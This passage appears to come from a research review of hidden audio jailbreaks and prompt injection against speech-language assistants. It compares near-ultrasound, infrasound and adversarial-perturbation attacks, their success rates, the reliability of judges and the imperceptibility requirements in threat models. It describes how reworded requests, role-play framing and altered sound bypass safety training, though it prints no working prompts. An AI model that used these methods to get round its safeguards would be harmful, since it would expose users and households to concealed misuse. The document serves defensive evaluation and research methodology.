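*MetaGuardian* (2025) puts the defence outside the device, in a small cover over the microphone. The cover's internal structure weakens sound in chosen frequency ranges before it reaches the microphone, so the by-products never form. The cover needs no power or software changes. The paper lists three difficulties with such materials: covering a wide enough range of frequencies, keeping the device working properly and fitting different device models.

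Near-ultrasound makes it harder to choose which frequencies to block. A microphone that rejects only sound above 20 kHz would let through a jailbreak like SWhisper. Blocking everything above 16 kHz would have almost no effect on a smart speaker's usefulness, but a phone may use the same microphone for commands and for recording a concert, and the recording would lose those frequencies.

A band limit on the recording looks more promising for infrasound. The attack studied by Zhang and colleagues added almost no energy in the audible band, so filtering out frequencies below 200 Hz should remove nearly all of what it added, although the remainder might still affect a model. Zhang and colleagues proposed a different defence, which detects the unusual low frequencies and asks the user for a second recording. This raised average accuracy under attack from 28.5% to 46.1%, but only because the second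 recording was clean. It would not help if the source of the infrasound were still running.

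## Does safety training hold against attacks that listeners cannot detect?

An assistant can refuse a harmful request even if nobody nearby hears it and no filter removes it. Published results make it hard to tell how often this happens, because most hidden attacks change several things at once. The attacker may hide the sound, word the request more persuasively and alter the audio to affect the model directly, and any of these could be why the model complies.

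### What a fair test needs

Suppose an attacker hides a request in a film's soundtrack, and a smart speaker gives a harmful answer in 40 of 100 attempts. If the speaker also gives a harmful answer to 38 of 100 people who ask aloud in the same words, its safety training was already weak against those words, and hiding them made little difference. But if it refuses nearly everyone who asks aloud, something about the hidden sound bypassed its training.

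A fair test therefore includes the same request made openly. Ideally, researchers would make it both in plain words and in the attacker's words, so that they could separate two effects:

effect of the wording = success of the attacker's words, spoken openly − success of plain words, spoken openly

effect of the hidden sound = success of the attacker's words, hidden − success of the attacker's words, spoken openly

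The researchers also need a listening test, with a stated margin and at the volume the attack needs, showing that people can't detect the sound. Questions about anything other than detection don't establish this. *AUDIOJAILBREAK* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) asked 30 people whether clips contained an instruction and whether it was harmful. For the concealed versions of the attack, most answers were that there was no instruction, a harmless one or an unclear one. Listeners evidently missed the harmful intent, but someone who heard an odd burst of noise could truthfully have answered "no instruction".

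Finally, someone has to decide which answers are harmful. Researchers usually give this job to another language model, so they need to check its decisions against people's. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, did so when they re-examined AdvWave-P, an existing attack, on the open model Qwen2-Audio. Their automated judge counted 76.7% of attempts on 520 requests as successful. One of the researchers then labelled 120 of the answers without knowing which version of the audio had produced them. The judge had counted 2 of 21 failures as successes (9.5%) and missed 13 of 99 successes (13.1%). A standard formula corrects for such errors:

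true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate)

Here the correction formula gives (0.767 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095 − 0.131), or about 87%, so the judge probably understated the attack's success. The researchers estimate a range of roughly 83% to 95%, because 21 failures are too few to measure the judge's false positives precisely. The correction also doesn't apply to other kinds of answer. For a measured rate of 5%, it gives about −6%, which is impossible.

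### How the published studies compare

The table lists six attacks on speech-language systems. One is from *Audio Jailbreak* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which built a set of spoken jailbreaks called AJailBench and then altered the audio, requiring only that the request keep its meaning.

| Attack | What people are supposed to miss | Listening evidence | Models and access | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
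| SWhisper, from Ling and colleagues | Any difference from background sound | ABX test with 32 adults | Commercial and open models, black-box | Up to 94% of requests not refused on commercial models |
| WhisperInject, from Dingeto and colleagues | The harmful purpose, while they recognise the carrier | Everyone recognised the carrier | Five open models, white-box | Average success of 46–75% and 71–81% on two benchmarks |
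| AdvWave-P, re-examined by Chen, Kim and colleagues | No claim about hearing, only a limit on the size of the change | Not part of the study | Qwen2-Audio, white-box | 77% success |
| AudioJailbreak, from Chen, Song and colleagues | The harmful intent | 30 people, asked about instructions | Ten open models, mostly white-box; GPT-4o-Audio, black-box | At least 46% on harmful requests for open models, 0% for GPT-4o-Audio |
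| Altered AJailBench, from Song and colleagues | No claim about hearing, only that the request keeps its meaning | People checked that the speech was intelligible | Five models, black-box | Success rises or falls depending on the judge |
| AudioHijack, from Chen and colleagues | Any alteration | Calculated scores only | 13 models, white-box | 79–96% hijacked, but not into giving harmful answers |

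None of the six meets all three conditions:

| Attack | Listeners shown not to detect it | Same request made openly | Judge checked against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWhisper | Partly (nobody under 21, one volume) | Partly (same wording, typed) | Not established |
| WhisperInject | No | Not established | Yes, on one benchmark |
| AdvWave-P | No | Yes | Yes, by one person |
| AudioJailbreak | No | Not established | Not established |
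| Altered AJailBench | No | Yes | Not established |
| AudioHijack | No | Not applicable | Not applicable |

AudioHijack is a prompt injection, so its success rate says little about refusal. The other five can each answer part of the question.

### Typed requests and plain speech

The natural baseline is how often a model answers a harmful request that someone simply speaks aloud. *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 246 harmful requests, both typed and spoken. On average, the models gave harmful answers to 17.0% of the typed requests and 21.5% of the spoken ones. People who checked 180 of the automated judge's decisions agreed with it almost perfectly (kappa = 0.97, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

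LLaMA-Omni and VITA-1.0 were less safe with speech than with text, which the researchers attributed to too little safety training on audio. SpeechGPT and Spirit LM were less safe with text, apparently because they understood speech poorly. A model can't answer a harmful request it doesn't understand, so a low attack success rate may reflect poor speech recognition rather than good safety training.

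AJailBench is harder because its 1,495 requests already contain wording meant to get round refusals. Song and colleagues compared each speech model with the text model it was built on. They scored answers by whether they lacked stock refusal phrases such as "Sorry, I can't", and separately by whether GPT-4o classified them as violating policy.

| Model | No refusal phrase, typed | No refusal phrase, spoken | Policy violation, typed | Policy violation, spoken |
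|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 19% | 50% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67% | 55% | 80% | 77% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 65% | 55% | 72% | 66% |
| LLaMA-Omni | 68% | 85% | 66% | 75% |

The paper concludes that the models' safety is highly consistent between text and audio. That is a fair description of Gemini's policy violations, but GPT-4o was 15 points safer with speech than with text, and LLaMA-Omni was 9 points less safe.

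Jailbreaks written for text may also succeed much less often when spoken. Chen, Song and colleagues found that such jailbreaks succeeded 42.7% of the time on text models but only 9.1% of the time when converted to speech for end-to-end models. Aloufi and colleagues found small differences in both directions. Phi-4 gave slightly more toxic answers to speech, while Qwen2-Audio gave slightly more toxic answers to text.

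How often models answer unsafely also depends on the type of harm. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that perceive the world from their user's viewpoint, tested this with audio. For physical harm, Gemini 3 Flash's rate of unsafe answers was 28 points below its average, while for psychological harm it was 17 points above. Most models there also did worse than average on privacy, whereas Aloufi and colleagues found relatively high refusal rates for privacy violations in the two models they tested.

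Baselines vary so much between studies that one taken from another study is a poor substitute for one measured on the same model with the same requests. Plain speech succeeded 21.5% of the time on Peng's 12 models and 7.1% on the ten open models that Feng and colleagues tested. Chen, Kim and colleagues measured 0.8% on Qwen2-Audio alone. An attack with a 20% success rate would seem to add no risk compared with the first baseline, but its rate would be 25 times the last.

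### How much the judge matters

Searching answers for refusal phrases is easy but can be badly misleading. In AJailBench, 93% of GPT-4o's answers to spoken requests for help with fraud contained a refusal phrase, yet the policy judge counted 56% of the answers as violations. At least 49% must therefore have contained a refusal phrase and still been counted as violations. GPT-4o may have apologised and then helped, or the judge may have scored the request instead of the answer. A person would have to read the answers to find out which.

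Altering the audio makes models look less safe on one score and safer on the other. For all five models that Song and colleagues tested with altered speech, the share of answers without a refusal phrase rose and the share judged to violate policy fell. For GPT-4o, the first share rose from 23.5% to 31.4% and the second fell from 35.0% to 24.9%.

A likely explanation is that the models understood the altered speech less well. The same judge rated each answer's relevance to the request, and relevance fell for every model. A model that mishears a request for a weapon and talks about gardening has neither refused nor done any harm. The paper also gives two sets of starting figures for refusal phrases. Measured against the other set, which includes the 19% for GPT-4o in the table above, the altered audio would have lowered the score for two of the five models.

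Dingeto and colleagues used three automated judges to score WhisperInject. People also rated the answers of three of the five models on one benchmark. The last column averages the automated judges' scores for those three models.

| Judge | JailbreakBench, five models | AdvBench, five models | AdvBench, three models that people rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 46% | 71% | 78% |
| JailbreakEval | 59% | 76% | 80% |
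| Llama Guard | 75% | 81% | 90% |
| People | not rated | not rated | 78% |

StrongREJECT scores each answer as

score = (1 if the model did not refuse, otherwise 0) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

where specificity and convincingness run from 0 to 1. Dingeto and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer scored at least 0.25. An answer that was half as specific as it could be and not at all convincing would just qualify.

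The human ratings match StrongREJECT's average almost exactly, which suggests that Llama Guard was too strict. Chen, Song and colleagues also found it too strict in their tests, where it flagged between 50% and 100% of the safe responses, including some that merely repeated the request. But two judges can reach the same average while disagreeing about individual answers. The people also rated only 69 answers, all on AdvBench. There are no human ratings to help choose between the automated judges on JailbreakBench, where their results are 28 points apart.

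The rate also depends on how many attempts count as one attack. The highest figure that Feng and colleagues report is 45.8%, but it counts a request as answered if any of 20 spoken variants succeeds. If every attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, then the chance of at least one success in 20 would be

1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46%

Real attempts are not independent, since a model may refuse some requests every time. Still, repeated attempts alone could account for much of that figure. A teenager alone in his bedroom can try 20 times, but an attacker using a film's soundtrack may get only one chance before the family hears the smart speaker give a strange answer.

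### SWhisper hides the request but also rewords it

SWhisper's 94% is for GLM-4-Air, a commercial text model that never received the near-ultrasound itself. Ling and colleagues recorded the sound, transcribed it with software and gave the model the transcript. In a cascade like this, hiding the sound can affect refusal only by causing transcription errors, and the software got only about two to four words in every hundred wrong, even with background noise.

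The researchers also typed the same wording into four models. In another experiment, they removed the main part of the wording designed to get round refusals. The table shows the share of requests each model did not refuse.

| Model | Typed, full wording | Hidden, full wording | Hidden, main part removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93% | 96% | not reported |
| Gemma-3-4B | 54% | 62% | 11% |
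| Qwen2.5-7B | 96% | 100% | 20% |
| Mistral-7B | 93% | 96% | 62% |
| DeepSeek | not reported | 78% | 11% |
| GLM-4-Air | not reported | 92% | 9% |
| Grok-4 | not reported | 78% | 18% |

Changing the wording lowered Grok-4's non-refusal rate from 78.0% to 17.8%. These rates are consistent with 39 of 50 requests and 8 of 45. If those counts are right, the 95% confidence intervals are 65% to 87% and 9% to 31%, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. Across the six models with both figures, the average rate fell from 84% to 22%. The hidden version did only 3 to 8 percentage points better than the typed one.

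One result doesn't fit this pattern. When Ling and colleagues developed the wording on a different model, Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse 46% to 58% of the hidden requests but only 22% to 27% of the typed ones. The two tests seem to have used different numbers of requests, so differences between the requests may explain the gap. Testing the same requests in openly audible speech would have settled whether they do.

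The case is less clear for end-to-end models, which receive the recorded audio. GLM-4-Voice failed to refuse 98% of requests, and Qwen-Omni-Turbo failed to refuse 58%. There was no baseline with openly spoken requests, so some of that could be due to distortion in the recording. Ling and colleagues also sent other jailbreak wordings by the same hidden route. The two that came through clearly scored 48% and 74% on GLM-4-Voice, and 16% and 52% on Qwen-Omni-Turbo, so the wording made a large difference even with the same delivery.

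Counting non-refusals also overstates the harm. When the judge accounted for how specific and convincing the answers were, GLM-4-Voice's score fell from 0.98 to 0.81 and Gemma's from 0.62 to 0.44. GLM-4-Air's fell only from 0.94 to 0.925, so the judge apparently found its compliant answers highly specific and convincing.

Safety training can also fail against attacks that listeners can hear. Feng and colleagues found that putting a harmful request in a fictional or role-playing frame raised its success rate from 7.1% to 37.6%, with nothing hidden. The highest average success rate in JALMBench, 96.2%, also comes from an attack that rewords the request. Peng and colleagues report that even GPT-4o-Audio, one of the more robust models they tested, failed to stay safe against it.

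The models may be able to identify these reworded requests as harmful. When Feng and colleagues added a written instruction to be careful, the success rate of the fictional framing dropped from 37.6% to 9.7%. But the same instruction made the models refuse nearly half of all harmless requests, so it may have made them more likely to refuse any request without making them better at detecting harm.

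SWhisper hides its request from people nearby who might otherwise notice and stop it, but the assistant fails to refuse mostly because of how the request is worded. A microphone that rejects near-ultrasound would block the hidden delivery, though someone speaking the same words aloud would probably still get an answer. Better training against the wording would help whether the request is hidden or spoken aloud.

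### When the sound itself changes the answer

WhisperInject is different because the audio contains no harmful request. The carrier is an innocent sentence, so persuasive wording can't explain the harmful answers. Dingeto and colleagues report average success rates of 46% to 75% on JailbreakBench and 71% to 81% on AdvBench, depending on the judge. For comparison, the ten models in Feng's study answered 7.1% of plainly spoken requests from JailbreakBench, though the models and the judge were different.

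Chen, Kim and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with AdvWave-P, because they put the same 520 spoken requests to the same model with and without the alteration. The success rate was 0.8% without it and 76.7% with it. The words stayed the same, so the altered sound must have caused the change. This is the strongest evidence here that safety training can hold against unaltered speech but fail when only the sound changes.

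The carrier in AdvWave-P, though, is the harmful request itself, spoken aloud. A family would hear a voice asking for something dangerous, whether or not they noticed the added noise, so the result isn't evidence about a hidden attack.

WhisperInject avoids that problem, but Dingeto and colleagues acknowledge that people may notice the distortion. In a newer listening test, five people who hadn't been told what to expect identified the sentence in all 66 clips, although there were only two sentences to identify.

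Both attacks also required full knowledge of the model and delivered the audio as a file. Dingeto and colleagues did not test WhisperInject over the air or on models whose internals the attacker can't see. Some ordinary processing, such as MP3 compression, weakened it on some models. As with the earlier attacks on speech recognisers, a version that worked through a loudspeaker would probably be easier to hear. These studies therefore do not show whether a perturbation too faint for people to detect could defeat safety training as often.

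The results for GPT-4o-Audio suggest that safety training may hold better against the kinds of attack it covers most thoroughly. Chen, Song and colleagues developed their attack on open models and then tried it on OpenAI's model. It never got GPT-4o-Audio to answer a harmful request. In a different test, they played the attack after an ordinary question, and it got the model to say a fixed rude phrase 13% to 34% of the time. They point out that safety training covers requests for bomb-making instructions far more thoroughly than it covers strange replies to innocent questions.

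The 0% result is encouraging, but the refusals may not all be due to training, because OpenAI also filters the model's inputs and outputs. The test also used a version of the attack without any concealment, so it doesn't show how GPT-4o-Audio would respond to a sound that people miss.

### What developers have disclosed

Attack studies mostly use small open models, because researchers can inspect them. People in a living room or on a call are more likely to use a commercial product, whose developer can run tests that outsiders can't.

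OpenAI's system cards for GPT-4o and GPT-Live partly answer this question. The GPT-4o card compares typed requests with clean synthetic speech, which provides a useful public baseline. OpenAI tested GPT-Live on altered audio with the separate safety checks switched off, a good way to isolate the effect of the model's own training. But the card doesn't report results for altered audio separately, so readers can't tell whether the alterations made any difference.

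Chen and colleagues sent examples of AudioHijack to Mistral AI and Microsoft, whose commercial voice agents it had hijacked. Ling and colleagues prepared reports for the companies whose models SWhisper affected. Chen, Song and colleagues told Meta that Llama Guard missed all of their attacks that produced the rude phrase. Repeating the attacks on updated versions would show whether the reports led to effective fixes.

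To show whether safety training survives a hidden attack, a system card would need to report separate refusal rates for a plain request, for the attacker's wording spoken aloud, and for the same wording or altered sound when listeners can't detect it. If the developer ran the tests both with and without its other safeguards, readers could also see how much of the protection comes from the model itself.

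## When should a threat model require that people cannot hear the attack, and how should it say so?

Some researchers make imperceptibility part of what counts as a successful attack. For Chen and colleagues, the altered audio has to make the assistant misbehave in the chosen way, and it also has to meet the condition

similarity(altered audio, original audio) > δ

where δ is the least similarity they will accept. Under this definition, a noisy recording that hijacks the assistant every time is a failure. Security researchers have argued about such limits since at least 2018, mostly over altered images, and many of their arguments also apply to sound.

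### The case against a limit

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) found no compelling example of a real product whose attackers would need to make changes that nobody could notice. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign, for instance, could knock the sign over instead of subtly altering it, though researchers often used the altered sign to justify work on tiny changes.

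They sorted attackers by what they are free to submit. The last column below adds a spoken equivalent for each type.

| What the attacker may submit | Example from Gilmer and colleagues | Spoken equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| A change that nobody can tell from the original | None found | A song that fans can't tell from the released version |
| A change that preserves the content | A pirated boxing match, cropped to evade copyright software | A noisy meeting recording that is still easy to follow |
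| Anything that doesn't arouse suspicion | An innocent-sounding advertisement that hijacks a voice assistant | A film soundtrack in a family's living room |
| Anything with the required content | Spam that still delivers its advertisement | A reworded jailbreak that still asks for the same harmful information |
| Anything at all | An attempt to unlock a stolen phone | A teenager alone with an assistant |

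A defence tuned to small changes may do nothing against large ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence then known for a program that reads handwritten digits. It was designed to withstand changes of up to 0.3 in any pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, and nobody had broken it within that limit. When Gilmer's team ignored the limit and altered only the background, leaving each digit easy to read, the defence failed every time. Drawing a random line across the image also defeated it, typically within six tries. ALMGuard was similarly weak against persuasive speech.

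Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* why a limit on how much an attacker may change the input suits jailbreaks particularly badly. The correct answer for an image depends on what it shows, so an attacker who replaces a cat with a dog and gets the answer "dog" has not fooled the model. The limit rules out such trivial cases. But an assistant should never give harmful instructions, whatever the input, so it should refuse a dangerous request whether the request is hidden or clearly audible.

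Whether a spoken command is a prompt injection depends on who gave it, so a command that a stranger shouts through the letterbox is just as unauthorised as one that nobody hears.

### The case for a limit

When a third party depends on people not noticing, a study that ignores their hearing exaggerates what the attacker can do.

A stated limit also makes claims testable. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that a claim of security is scientific only if some experiment could contradict it. No model is secure against an attacker who can rewrite its internal values, so researchers have to restrict the attacker somehow. A common restriction is

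*D*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ ε

where *x* is the original input, *x*′ is the altered one, *D* measures the difference between them and ε is the largest difference allowed. Researchers can then ask how often the system fails when an attacker makes the best possible use of that allowance. *RobustBench* (2020), a benchmark for image classifiers, uses this approach and defines each threat model as a set of allowed changes.

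Without such shared rules, results are hard to compare. NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), says that results in this field are "routinely incomparable" because researchers use different assumptions and methods. Studies of spoken attacks have the same problem because they use different listening tests.

Stating a limit is also fair to defenders. In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues say that anyone who claims to have broken a defence must stay within the threat model its designers stated. By that rule, only a successful attack that people cannot hear would break Dompteur, because its designers aimed only to make successful attacks audible.

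### Replies on both sides

Critics reply that the usual limits don't measure perception. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) acknowledges that imperceptibility is hard to measure and that researchers often use a calculated distance instead. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tested how well such a substitute works for images. People marked 7% of image pairs as different when no pixel changed by more than 2 steps out of 255, 11% at 4 steps, and 39% at 8. Rando and colleagues give 8 steps as an example of the simple limits researchers used in the field's early years. Two studies that use this limit are comparable, but their attacks may still be easy to see.

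Carlini and colleagues accept that limits of this kind are artificial, but defend them as a minimum standard because a system that fails within the limit will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. A larger limit allows every change that a smaller one does, so an attacker who makes the best use of it will do at least as well. Gilmer and colleagues point out that if a study finds attackers doing worse under a larger limit, its test was probably incomplete.

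This argument applies to audio attacks only if the realistic attacker can do everything the limited one can. Many studies limit how audible an attack may be but give the attacker full knowledge of the model and let him submit the audio as a file. A visitor with a loudspeaker can be as loud as he likes, but he has neither that knowledge nor a way to submit a file. An assistant that fails against a quiet audio file might therefore withstand the visitor.

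Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of Gilmer's paper, partly disagreed with it. Goodfellow thought research on small changes could be useful basic science, and developers should choose defences according to the conditions their systems will face. In an example from Goodfellow's earlier work, one defended model was better than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Developers could apply the same reasoning to a defence against hidden sounds that also makes an assistant refuse harmless requests.

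Researchers could also report results across a range of perturbation levels instead of choosing a single limit. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) calls the usual assumption of a small, bounded change "restrictive and misleading", and proposes comparing people and models across changes of every size. For a spoken attack, researchers could plot the attack's success rate and the listeners' detection rate against the perturbation level. Readers could then apply whatever limit suited their setting.

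Much of the dispute comes from treating attack studies and defence studies alike. Requiring imperceptibility strengthens a claim about an attack, because the attacker has to satisfy an extra condition, but weakens a claim about a defence, because the defence has to withstand fewer attacks. A researcher who says that a third party could hijack a smart speaker while the family is listening should therefore show that the family wouldn't notice. A company that says its assistant is safe should test it against audible attacks as well.

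### What a human witness is worth

A person can stop an attack only if she is within earshot, notices the sound, finds it suspicious and acts before the harm is done. If each probability below assumes that the previous steps have happened, then

chance of stopping the attack = P(present) × P(notices) × P(suspects) × P(acts in time)

Suppose a smart speaker carries out commands immediately, and someone is in the room during 60% of attacks. That person notices the sound 50% of the time, finds a sound they notice suspicious 40% of the time, and manages to intervene 25% of the time when suspicious. The chance of stopping an attack is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 3%. Making the sound undetectable would raise the attacker's chance of getting past people only from 97% to 100%.

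On a video call with an assistant that waits for approval, the figures might be 95%, 90%, 80% and 90%. People would then stop the attack about 62% of the time, so an undetectable sound would give the attacker a serious advantage.

The first probability is zero when an assistant collects recordings from the web by itself and nobody plays them. Gilmer and colleagues make a similar distinction for face recognition. An intruder needs a disguise that looks like a real face only if guards are watching the entrance. Otherwise, he can hold up anything that fools the camera.

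People may also hear a noise without suspecting an attack. Gilmer and colleagues note that whether people spot a change depends on how much time and motivation they have to look for one. They also ask whether a slight change to a clean recording would arouse less suspicion than a brief burst of noise, and conclude that this depends on where the device is. A crackle might seem normal in a busy kitchen but suspicious during a quiet conference call.

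The last probability depends mostly on the assistant. If it sends an email within a second of hearing a command, even an alert listener will be too late to stop it. She may still be able to cancel an order or change a password, and if she reports the noise, the developer may stop the next attack. Gilmer and colleagues mention that an attacker may be able to use a less noticeable attack for longer or deny responsibility for it more easily.

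The assistant's response can also reveal the attack. Gilmer and colleagues consider their voice-assistant example interesting only if the device doesn't confirm the command aloud. If a smart speaker announces that it has unlocked the front door, people at home will know something is wrong even if nobody could hear the command. An attacker who doesn't mind them hearing a harmful answer has little reason to hide the request. A threat model should therefore specify whether the assistant responds aloud, on a screen or with a silent action.

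Eisenhofer and colleagues argue that an attack "significantly loses its malicious impact in practice" once people can hear it. That is plausible for the video call but not for the smart speaker that acts at once. Developers can make a witness more useful by having the assistant ask before it does anything risky, but they also need protection that works when nobody is there. Vassilev and colleagues suggest designing systems on the assumption that prompt injection is possible, for example by using several models with different permissions.

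### How official taxonomies treat perceptibility

The main official and industry taxonomies don't require an attack to be imperceptible. NIST describes imperceptibility as a common constraint when attackers try to fool systems that classify images or other data. But its glossary defines an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a model misclassify or misbehave, and NIST doesn't mention human perception in its definitions of jailbreak and prompt injection. NIST lists hiding an injected instruction as one of several techniques, such as by placing text where a document's readers can't see it.

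MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, also treats hiding the attack as optional. Its entry on prompt injection by third parties, *Indirect*, says malicious prompts "may be hidden or obfuscated from the user". A separate entry, *LLM Prompt Obfuscation*, covers attempts to hide prompts from people, automated safeguards or both.

Even if people can't hear an attack, they may be able to find it in other ways. One of MITRE's examples is an instruction in the tags of an audio file, which normally hold details such as the artist's name. It makes no sound, so it would pass any listening test, but anyone who viewed the tags could read it.

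OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, also defines attacks by their purpose. Its *Input threats* covers any input that an attacker crafts for malicious ends. In August, OWASP (2026) released a new list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. According to the security company Invicti (2026), prompt injection is still first, and the entry now includes cross-modal attacks, in which an instruction reaches the model through a medium such as sound or images.

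A loud command that hijacks an assistant is therefore an attack under all these definitions. Researchers who call an attack imperceptible are making an additional claim, which they can't rely on an official definition to explain.

### What a usable statement includes

The table lists what readers need to know to judge such a claim, with entries from an imagined listening test.

| Item | Why it matters | Imagined test |
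|---|---|---|
| Listeners and their ages | Teenagers may hear sounds that adults can't | 60 adults aged 25 to 55 and 10 teenagers aged 13 to 17 |
| Playback level and equipment | Turning up the volume can reveal a sound, and loudspeakers can add others | Laptop loudspeaker, 60 dB SPL at the listener |
| Background | Other noise can mask the sound | Office noise at 45 dB SPL |
| Whether listeners have the original | A comparison makes small changes easier to find | Yes |
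| Attention | Busy people miss sounds | Full attention, with no other task |
| Criterion | "Imperceptible" has several meanings | Undetectable |
| Detection rate ruled out, with confidence | A score near chance may conceal some detection | Above 7% for adults, at 95% confidence; none for teenagers |

The last entry comes from an ABX test in which 60 adults each completed 20 trials. They were right in 612 of 1,200 trials, or 51%. The formula for equivalence testing gives an upper confidence limit of about 53.4% on their accuracy, which corresponds to detection in about 7% of trials. The best adult got 15 out of 20, but if all 60 were guessing, there would be about a 71% chance of at least one doing that well.

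Six of the teenagers also scored at chance. The other four got all 20 trials right, so they could hear the attack. With only ten teenagers tested, the 95% confidence interval for the share of their age group who could hear it is wide, from 12% to 74%.

### The same results in three settings

Suppose researchers had written three threat models before running this test.

| | File upload | Shared office | Home with children |
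|---|---|---|---|
| Who may hear the attack | Nobody until the assistant has acted | Adults aged 25 to 55 | Adults aged 25 to 55 and teenagers |
| Playback | None | Laptop loudspeaker, 60 dB SPL | Laptop loudspeaker, 60 dB SPL |
| Background | Not applicable | Office noise at 45 dB SPL | Quiet living room |
| Original and attention | Not applicable | Original available, full attention | Original available, full attention |
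| Criterion | None | Undetectable | Undetectable |
| Detection rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | None | 10%, on average | 10%, on average in each age group |
| **Verdict** | **No listening test needed** | **Requirement met** | **Requirement not met** |

In the first setting, the manager uploads the supplier's recording and asks for a summary without playing it, so only the attack success rate matters. The attack would be just as dangerous if every listener in the test had heard it.

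The test meets the office requirement because it rules out an average detection rate above 7% for adults, and the limit was 10%. Colleagues who are working and don't have the original to compare would probably notice the attack even less often. But the limit applies to each person, not to the whole office. If six colleagues each had an independent 7% chance of detecting the sound, there would be about a 35% chance that at least one of them did. To keep the group's chance below 10%, each person's rate would have to be below about 1.7%. Ruling out a higher rate would take roughly 9,000 trials, even if listeners scored exactly 50%.

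The attack doesn't meet the requirement at home, because four of the teenagers heard it over office noise and would probably hear it at least as well in a quiet living room. Combining the two groups would hide this, because overall accuracy would be just under 54%.

The conclusion about the home would be less clear if the researchers had required only that people not notice the attack. Teenagers who can tell it from the original audio when they hear both might still miss it while watching a film. Only a test on families who hadn't been warned could show whether they do.
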